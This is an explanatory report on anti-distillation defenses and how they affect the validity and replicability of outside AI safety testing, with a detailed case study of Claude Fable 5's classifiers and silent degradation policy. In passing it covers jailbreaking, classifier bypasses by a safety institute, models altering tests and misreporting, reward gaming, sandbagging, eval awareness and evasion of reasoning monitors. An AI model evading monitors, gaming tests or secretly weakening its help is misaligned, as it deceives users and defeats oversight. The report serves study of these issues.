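# Anti-distillation defenses and the reproducibility of external AI safety research

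## How a model is copied through its API, and how outsiders test one

AI companies use anti-distillation defenses to stop others from training rival models on their models' outputs. A company may hide part of what its model writes, change or mark the text, or restrict which accounts can request it. Safety researchers outside the company also collect the model's outputs, often in bulk, so these defenses can alter what they measure and prevent a second team from repeating their work.

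People who copy a model and outsiders who test one usually reach it through its API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The user's program sends a text prompt to the provider's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer. The provider charges for the text in both directions. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on the provider's servers. Specialists call this arrangement structured access. The provider decides what the API accepts and returns, and can change either without changing the model's name.

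### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, where it had a narrower meaning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Classic distillation trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. This divergence is the sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

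Companies that sell access to a model through an API do not release its full list of probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, therefore noted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the classic method of distillation does not work on such models, and that what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) also distinguishes matching the teacher's probabilities, which requires access to the model's internals, from training on the text it generates, which does not.

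In the text-only method, the builder of the student gathers prompts, sends each one to the teacher and stores the answers. The builder then discards the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompt-answer pairs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For a prompt x and a stored answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it lowers the sum of −log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where q is the probability the student gives to a token based on the prompt and the tokens before it. This makes the student more likely to write each token the teacher wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning small Qwen and Llama models on text from its own larger model R1.

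That text consisted of reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Traces are the most sought-after material for distillation. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that answers without the reasoning behind them would be very hard to train on, and that datasets for this stage contain about a million prompts. A teacher model can also grade a student's attempts, rank pairs of answers or write new exercises.

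Much distillation is routine. AI companies distill their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. Nvidia's Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2's Olmo models were distilled from a mixture of open and closed models. In court proceedings between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and he answered "Partly."

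### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories used resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account when it was banned. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

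Later counts were far higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published a month later, reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. All these figures come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect.

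The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student gained from them. Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a large model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that the other two laboratories together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. Ai2's Olmo 3 used a dataset of 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage. But teacher data can also make a student worse, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers get more of their results from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

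Commercial interest explains much of the effort to stop copying, but the companies also make a safety argument. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and argued in February that illicit copies were unlikely to keep such safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, makes the same argument. It is technically plausible because some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and training on a model's answers doesn't copy those programs. In September Anthropic reported from its own research that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges hardly touch those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

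In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman extend the argument to the developers themselves. Several AI companies decide what to release by asking how much risk a model adds to what is already available. A capable copy without safeguards raises the existing level of risk, which makes a riskier release easier to justify. Wildeford and Bearman concede that it is unclear and disputed how much capability distillation transfers. The argument also assumes that the copying company won't add its own safeguards, though nothing prevents it from doing so.

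In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written in May, Lambert called "distillation attacks" a horrible term because it ties a standard research technique to the conduct of a few companies. Lambert objects to how those companies got the data, by faking identities or by jailbreaking the model (tricking it past its restrictions) to obtain reasoning that its developer meant to withhold, and would call that jailbreaking or abuse. With a bill and an executive order already under way, Lambert worries that loosely worded rules could hurt Western academics and small companies more than the laboratories they target.

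The industry has no single term. Anthropic was still using "distillation attacks" in October, although the Frontier Model Forum had used a narrower term, "adversarial distillation", in its February brief. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also uses the narrower term, and defines it as the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. That definition addresses only part of Lambert's objection, because it depends on whether the provider gave permission. Most providers' terms forbid using outputs to build competing models, but for years the providers hardly enforced them. If a university group trained a small open model on a closed model's answers, under its own name and on a paid account, it might count as adversarial by OpenAI's definition, though it would have done nothing wrong by Lambert's.

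### What an outside safety test looks like from the server

An external evaluation is a test of a model by people who do not work for its developer. A team that wants to measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests might write several hundred of them, perhaps each in several wordings, and use a script to send each prompt to the API many times. The team repeats prompts because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and full instructions on the next. If the true rate of compliance is 5 percent, 100 independent answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and 1,000 answers reduce it to about 0.7. The team saves every transcript, has people or a second model grade the answers, and publishes a score, ideally with the prompts and settings so that others can check it.

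A copier does much the same as a safety evaluator, up to the point where the evaluator grades the answers. According to Anthropic, the hallmarks of copying are massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. A safety test has the first two by design and often the third, because evaluators concentrate on the abilities that make a model powerful, such as writing software or reasoning through scientific problems. Evaluators also routinely ask a model to explain its reasoning, or to grade answers and justify the grades, and the Frontier Model Forum lists both as methods of adversarial distillation. The Forum acknowledges that every method it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection hard.

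The same saved transcripts can be used both to test a model and to copy it. In a personal project, Kashyap took 2,276 logs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempting SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, kept the 747 in which the repair passed its tests, and turned them into training data. Once answers have left the provider's servers, the provider cannot see whether they are used to score the model or to train another one.

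*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured how closely evaluation traffic resembles distillation traffic. Khilar developed a detector on about a million real chat messages. It searches each week's prompts for groups of accounts whose questions are jointly unusual compared with earlier weeks. Khilar then added simulated groups of 3 or 10 harmless accounts working through the test questions of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. These groups set off the detector in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, as often as simulated distillation did. Khilar concludes, "A customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller." The messages came from consumer chat, and the study treated each internet address as an account. The alarm threshold would probably be higher on an API full of automated jobs, and both evaluators and copiers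 might set it off less often there.

Other results suggest fewer false alarms for innocent users. Liu and Guo (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, agree that single copying requests often resemble ordinary ones, so they compare whole batches of requests with past traffic. Their method wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of benign batches and caught every batch that came purely from an attacker. When Khilar tested a detector of this design on the chat data, the false alarm rate was 11.6 percent at a setting that should have produced 1 percent. Neither average is much evidence about evaluators, who make up so little of the traffic that a detector could be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of them. Some defenders expect to flag evaluators by mistake. The security firm Security Arsenal (2026) published a rule for spotting bulk collection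 from AI services, and it lists engineers running batches of evaluations as the false positive to expect.

### Validity, replicability and comparability

A defense that catches an evaluator, or that applies to every user, can spoil a test in three separate ways.

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. This happened to almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anyone who tested Kimi's safety through an affected account was therefore measuring Claude's safety instead.

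A test is replicable if another team that repeats it on the same named model gets the same result within sampling error. Users could once see the reasoning traces of Google's Gemini models, and prominent early research on reasoning used them. Google then hid the traces, so a later team could no longer collect that data from the public interface. Lambert thinks Google likely hid them out of fear of distillation.

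Scores from different models, dates or accounts are comparable if testers obtained them under similar conditions. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes resellers in China who charge for a leading model but send some requests to a cheaper one. Scores obtained through such a reseller are not comparable with scores from the developer's own API, even if both are reported under the same model name.

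A test can give reproducible results without measuring the intended model. If Moonshot had forwarded every request to another model, two teams testing Kimi would have got closely matching results, but both would have been wrong about which model they had tested.

The main defenses threaten these properties in different ways:

- Hidden reasoning replaces the trace with a summary or an encrypted record, which threatens the validity of any test that treats the visible text as the model's actual working, and the replicability of studies that used full traces.
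- Altered text keeps answers readable but makes them poor training material, as in the method that Kolter (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, presents, or changes answers only for suspected copiers, as three US agencies recommended in the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026); it threatens validity, and the selective kind also threatens comparability between accounts.
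- Watermarks steer the choice of words into a pattern that the provider can later detect, which threatens validity where a test depends on how much repeated answers vary.
- Withheld token probabilities force researchers to estimate from many samples what they could once read off directly, which threatens the replicability of older studies and comparability with models that still report the figures.
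- Account limits, from caps on volume to identity checks and bans, threaten replicability most, because a second team may be unable to collect as many answers as the first, or any at all.

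## Claude Fable 5: silent changes, visible fallbacks and the scores that resulted

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time the most capable model open to the general public. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. The launch announcement, which Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the classifiers' subjects. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and promised to tell users whenever one occurred.

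Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. It covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", or building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. These requests would not trigger a fallback. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but Simon Willison's blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) preserves the original wording.

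Anthropic estimated that the silent safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The rate within those organizations could have been much higher, depending on how much traffic they sent. Anthropic would have weakened 30 percent of their answers if they together sent 0.1 percent of all traffic, or 3 percent if they sent 1 percent.

Anthropic gave safety as its reason. Its *System Card* (2026) says the company worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it is unsure how severe that risk is. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worries about most are also the most willing to break those terms.

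### How a provider can weaken answers without switching models

Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as example methods. It did not detail how it applied them, but all three are standard techniques.

In prompt modification, the provider's server rewrites a user's request or adds an instruction to it, such as to keep the answer general, before passing it to the model. The user sees only the original prompt and the answer.

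A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h. Researchers can look for a direction v that corresponds to a trait, for instance by averaging h over prompts that bring out the trait and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. While the model writes, the server replaces h with h + αv, where α sets how much to strengthen or weaken the trait. With a vector for technical detail and a negative α, the answers should become vaguer.

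Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation, the add-on to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model calculates with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 add-on holds 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. A server can apply the add-on to one request and drop it for the next. A provider could train it on mediocre answers to questions about training infrastructure.

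None of these methods changes the model's name or leaves a mark in the transcript. Anthropic expected them to have little effect on anything except frontier LLM development, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The launched version did not raise Anthropic's measures of distress. The problems with the prototypes suggest that an intervention aimed at one skill can disturb a model's behavior more widely, which is a concern for external researchers who test that behavior.

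### The objections and the case for silence

Criticism began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported criticism from open-source researchers, former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually side with the company. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as it had for biology.

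Other critics feared that the restrictions would prevent academics from benchmarking the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. They had good reason. Companies and outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to speed up AI research, which has a chapter in Anthropic's system card. An outside team testing Fable 5 for this ability through the public API would have sent it tasks about training pipelines and distributed training, which the safeguard targeted. The model would have scored too low, and the team would have reported that it was less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. Collecting more answers would not have exposed the error, because Anthropic would have weakened those too, and a second team would probably have replicated the false result.

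The silent safeguard could also have confused tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. An answer that a provider has weakened can look the same in a transcript as one that the model weakened deliberately, so evaluators could have mistaken the effect of Anthropic's safeguard for sandbagging.

Safety researchers also use models as assistants, and it was unclear which of their requests the safeguard covered, because training a model to be safer takes much the same code as training it to be more capable. Users who received a weakened answer by mistake could not tell, so they could not report the error, and outsiders could not check the figure of 0.03 percent. Mowshowitz also noticed a tension within the system card, where Anthropic lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned Claude could cause harm.

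A statement to developers, which Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), gives Anthropic's reasons for making the safeguard invisible. According to the statement, users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic also said that an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Mowshowitz adds that evaders learn from each visible downgrade which wordings fail, so the provider has to widen the filter, which then catches more innocent users.

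Silence may therefore have been the less harmful option, judged only by the answers people received. Mowshowitz accepts this but still considers the policy indefensible, because it harmed everyone who had reason to suspect a silent change. Mowshowitz argues that an open downgrade in 0.3 percent of cases would do less damage than a secret one in 0.03 percent that makes people doubt 3 percent of their queries. Anthropic's use of visible notices for biology and cybersecurity also weakens the case for silence, because a successful evader could do at least as much harm in those fields. Anthropic had already accepted the risk of probing there, with very broad filters as a consequence.

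### The reversal

Anthropic reversed its decision late on June 10, the day after the launch, and apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It announced that requests flagged for frontier LLM development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as requests about biology and cybersecurity already did. It also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which is consistent with its earlier argument for keeping the changes silent.

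Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also justified this by saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their chips and reduce the American lead. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited the company with a quick correction but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

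On June 11 Anthropic replaced the description in the system card and recorded the change in a list of revisions. According to the new text, what users see when a classifier fires depends on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and a notice names the model that handled the request. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can turn on automatic fallback, and the API response then records that another model answered.

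### Distillation already had a visible filter

Some press reports confused the silent safeguard with the defense against distillation. The launch announcement had promised a visible fallback for distillation, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported it on the first day. The original passage in the system card also listed distillation among the subjects with visible measures, in contrast to frontier LLM development. Yet WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reported that suspected distillation requests "will now fall back visibly", implying that they had not done so before. Quiroz-Gutierrez mistakenly described the silent safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, although Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back.

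The two safeguards are meant to detect different things. Someone who distills Fable 5 can ask about any subject and may never mention AI, while an engineer at a rival company may ask one question about spreading a training run over thousands of chips and never train a model on the answer. A filter for one kind of request could easily miss the other.

Anthropic built a way to secretly weaken selected answers and used it in a public product, though not against suspected distillers in this episode. Other proposals would apply the same idea to suspected distillers.

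### How often the filters fired on tests

With visible fallbacks, evaluators could tell when something had interfered with their tests, but they still had to decide what to do about it. The filters were broad. Understanding AI reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on June 10 but received a normal answer shortly afterwards.

In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the independent tester seconds0 gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, using the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, or 36 percent. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

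Because Opus 4.8 answered every question through the same software, the blocks must have come from Fable 5's own filters. The tester also concludes that the filters are stricter on school biology than on virology. This is less certain, because with 15 questions per subject, the difference between 15 blocked and 11 blocked could be chance. The tester warns that Anthropic can retune the filters at any time without changing the model, so the rates apply only to the time of the test.

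Fallback rates varied with a benchmark's subject matter. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm that evaluated Fable 5 before launch with fallback switched on, recorded fallbacks in about 8 percent of tasks across its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. Most came from scientific questions. The rate was 9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2 percent on GDPval-AA, the firm's test of office work. Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of ordinary sessions, so benchmarks with many science questions triggered the filters more often than everyday use did.

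Fallbacks could also lower scores on software tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a model real tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic reported 88.0 percent for Mythos 5, 84.3 percent for Fable 5 and 82.7 percent for Opus 4.8. A classifier stopped Fable 5 in 20.9 percent of trials, and Opus 4.8 finished the task in those trials. Fable 5 kept only 1.6 points of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. However, each score is based on about 445 trials and has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

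Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block the entire category of work that the benchmark tests. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. With fallback switched on, Opus 4.8 would have answered in place of Fable 5, so the result would have been an Opus 4.8 score. Anthropic did publish scores for Mythos 5 (84 to 93 percent, depending on the number of attempts) and Opus 4.8 (79 to 88 percent).

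### Three scores for one test

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company, which runs public and private benchmarks, met so many refusals that it let Opus 4.8 handle the tasks Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch, Vals AI also calculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. This barely changed its overall index, which went from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score dropped from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and its rank fell from second to 94th.

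The two GPQA scores also reveal roughly how Fable 5 did on the questions it answered itself. Let f be the share of questions refused, a Fable 5's accuracy on the rest, and b the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the refused questions. If both scores come from the same answers, then:

- with fallback, (1 − f)a + fb = 93.18 percent;
- with refusals as failures, (1 − f)a = 55.56 percent.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives fb = 37.62 percent. Opus 4.8 cannot have answered more questions correctly than it received, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.62 percent of the test. Fable 5 also answered at least 55.56 percent itself, so it refused at most 44.44 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89 and 100 percent.

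Anthropic reported 94.1 percent for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without these filters. If Fable 5 was equally accurate on the questions that reached it, the filters blocked about 41 percent of the test, which explains the low score. On the same assumption, Opus 4.8 answered about 92 percent of the blocked questions correctly, so the high score depended heavily on that model.

| Score | Result on GPQA Diamond | The question it answers |
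|---|---|---|
| Blended (fallback answers count) | 93.18% | How often does a customer with fallback switched on get a correct answer? |
| Refusal-as-failure | 55.56% | How often does a customer without fallback get a correct answer from Fable 5? |
| Untouched-only (refused questions left out) | 89–100%, by the calculation above | How accurate is Fable 5 on the questions that its filters let through? |

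The untouched-only score comes closest of the three to measuring Fable 5 itself, but the filters make the test easier or harder than the original, depending on which questions they remove. On GPQA, they probably removed much of the biology and chemistry and left the physics. To compare Fable 5 with another model this way, evaluators must score the other model on the same remaining questions.

Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on its own software tasks. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Tessl left out 26 tasks, less than 3 percent of the total, that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those tasks counted as zeros for Fable 5, its average would fall to about 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then score higher, provided it did about as well on the 26 as on the others.

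Agents' Last Exam tests whether AI agents can complete long professional tasks. Two research groups linked to UC Berkeley lead the project, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund it. The evaluators ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task when a classifier fired. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

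The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. It passed 22.8 percent of those it completed alone, compared with 23.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Where Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, the pass rate was 17.6 percent. The tasks that triggered the filters may have been harder to begin with, so the gap between 22.8 and 17.6 does not show how much the fallback lowered the pass rate. The composite rate was 22.0 percent, but it would be 21.0 percent if 35 percent of the tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, so the published figures probably do not all cover the same tasks.

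For safety tests, the right score depends on the danger being assessed. Someone who wants to know how much help a criminal could get from the public product should include the fallback, because the criminal can use it too. Someone who wants to know what would happen if thieves stole the weights, or if attackers got past the filters, needs a test without filters, and none of the three scores comes from one. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, Britain's AI Security Institute took a few hours to get past the filters and have the model carry out a single offensive cyber request, and two days to extend the method to longer tasks.

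Anthropic could test either configuration, and it ran its agent safety tests only on Mythos 5 so that the filters would not obscure the model's behavior. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake because the public uses Fable 5 with its filters on. Publishing results for both would have answered this objection. Most outside evaluators had no such choice, because Mythos 5 was closed to the public.

### ARC Prize and the 30-day rule

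The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests because of a different safeguard. The foundation maintains ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles that test abstract reasoning, and keeps some of the puzzles private. If these leaked, developers could train models on them, and a high score would no longer show that a model can solve unfamiliar problems. Testing a commercial model requires sending private puzzles to the provider's servers, so the foundation requires every provider to agree not to store any of the data.

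Anthropic made 30-day storage of prompts and answers a condition of using Fable 5. ARC Prize refused to submit its private questions on those terms, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing them over. Some other evaluators also held back private questions. The policy threatened comparisons between models, because Fable 5 had no verified scores to compare with those of models from companies that agreed to store nothing.

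Mowshowitz defends the storage rule as a way to make malicious use detectable. The rule is also useful against distillation, because a detector like Khilar's needs several weeks of traffic and could not run if the company deleted every prompt immediately.

The Batch's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic dropped the 30-day requirement for its next major model, Claude Opus 5, along with many of the fallbacks on harmless science questions. When Opus 5 came out on July 24, ARC Prize published verified results in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), including 30.2 percent on its newest test, ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20 percent. The same article gives the previous record as 7.8 percent, held by GPT-5.6 Sol, so ARC Prize evidently did not treat the Fable-class figure as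 an official record.

### What carries over to distillation filters

The fallback rates above mainly measure Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity filters. Artificial Analysis traced most of its fallbacks to scientific questions, and Vals AI cited biology and cybersecurity. Neither blamed the distillation classifier, though both send repetitive, automated traffic that can resemble distillation. This is weak evidence that the classifier tolerated ordinary benchmarking. Artificial Analysis had arranged its early access with Anthropic, so its experience may not match that of an unknown researcher with a new account.

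If the distillation classifier did flag a safety test, Opus 4.8 would answer some of the questions or the API would refuse them, and evaluators would have to choose among the same three scores. They might find it harder to predict which questions would be affected. A biology filter reacts mainly to the content of a request, so two teams that ask the same question at about the same time should get similar treatment. Anthropic's published signs of copying include volume and repetition, which build up during a run. A filter based on them could interrupt a test halfway through, or interrupt one team but not another that asked fewer questions.

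### Later changes to the filters

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and restored it in July under the same name, with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, the score fell by more than 10 points to 54.8 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks in which the model diagnoses faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. On tasks that involved connecting pieces of software, it fell by only 2 points.

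Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sent more harmless debugging requests to Opus 4.8. Its results on APEX-Agents, which tests professional work outside software engineering, support that explanation. The score there barely moved, from 43.6 to 43.3 percent. If Anthropic had weakened the model itself, both scores would probably have fallen noticeably. A team that repeated Mercor's June test in July, with the same tasks and model name, would have failed to replicate the result, and without a record of the fallbacks it would have struggled to find out why.

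Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallback models. Artificial Analysis found that fallbacks produced about 4 percent of the output tokens on its index. The 8 percent figure for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, so the two figures can't be compared to judge whether the filters became less strict.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. This time the company published the number of fallbacks for some benchmarks, so all three scores can be calculated exactly for those. The effect was largest on SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Other models helped with 195 of its 262 tasks. The blended score was 22.90 percent (60 tasks solved), and the refusal-as-failure score was 10.69 percent (28 tasks solved). Fable 5.1 therefore solved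 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, an untouched-only score of 41.8 percent.

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 score depended much less on how fallbacks were treated, because only 23 of 267 tasks involved one. The blended score was 85.02 percent, counting refusals as failures gave 79.03 percent, and leaving out the 23 tasks gives 86.5 percent. Publishing the number of fallbacks takes an evaluator almost no effort and lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

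The filters continued to affect biologists. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* praises the model's statistical work but reports that it still refused many harmless biological tasks. On most of the company's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. None of the three scoring methods neatly fits a refusal at that stage, because the model has already done some of the work.

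In September Vals AI also tested Fable 5.1 on its RSI Index, five tasks in which a model carries out language-model research on its own. This is close to the work that the silent safeguard targeted in June. Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03 percent, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10 percent. Any filter that remained on frontier LLM development did not keep it from first place, though Vals AI's announcement gives no count of fallbacks for these tasks. Under the June policy, a low score on such a test could have resulted from either a weak model or a hidden safeguard. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the filters may have changed since the September tests.

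## Hidden and locked reasoning in Claude and GPT models

Many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's defenses against distillation protect the reasoning trace. Neither company shows users the trace itself. Users get a summary or nothing, plus an encrypted copy that only the company's servers can decrypt. During 2026 both companies also tightened the rules for sending that copy back, which made some kinds of safety research harder to do and to reproduce.

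### Why copiers and safety researchers both want the trace

People who copy models value the reasoning trace because it records failed approaches and the checks that caught mistakes, which the answer alone does not. The Frontier Model Forum considers copying from traces one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. OpenAI calls the trace "protected reasoning" and warns that it can reveal information withheld from the final answer.

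Safety researchers read traces for that same extra information. A model may write in its trace that it altered a program's tests, then tell the user that the program passes them all. It may write that the task looks like an evaluation, which makes its good behavior weaker evidence of how it acts elsewhere. It may also plan to exploit the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward gaming. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI considers the trace a potentially richer signal for monitoring than actions and final answers alone. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that keeping traces useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research.

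Traces are imperfect evidence. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read the trace, though largely in tests that instructed them to. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of recognizing evaluations. Mowshowitz expects that this kind of monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter. If that is right, hiding traces will hinder outside researchers less over time. But OpenAI needed full traces to find the trend, and an outside team with only summaries could neither confirm it nor notice if it accelerated.

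### What users get instead of the trace

When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns a "thinking block" ahead of the answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes the block's two parts. A text field can hold a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model from the one the user asked for. A second field, called the signature, holds the full reasoning trace in encrypted form, and no setting returns a readable version of that trace.

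On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, the text field is empty by default, but a developer can turn the summary on with one parameter. The protection against copiers therefore comes from the summarizing and the encryption, not from the empty field, which Anthropic presents mainly as a way to start the answer sooner. OpenAI also shows users only summaries, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

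A researcher who reads summaries sees only what the summarizer keeps. Suppose 20 percent of the traces from each of two models contain a remark that the model is being tested, but the summarizer keeps 80 percent of these remarks for the first model and 50 percent for the second. The researcher would find the remark in 16 percent of the first model's summaries and 10 percent of the second's, and would wrongly conclude that the second model is less aware of tests.

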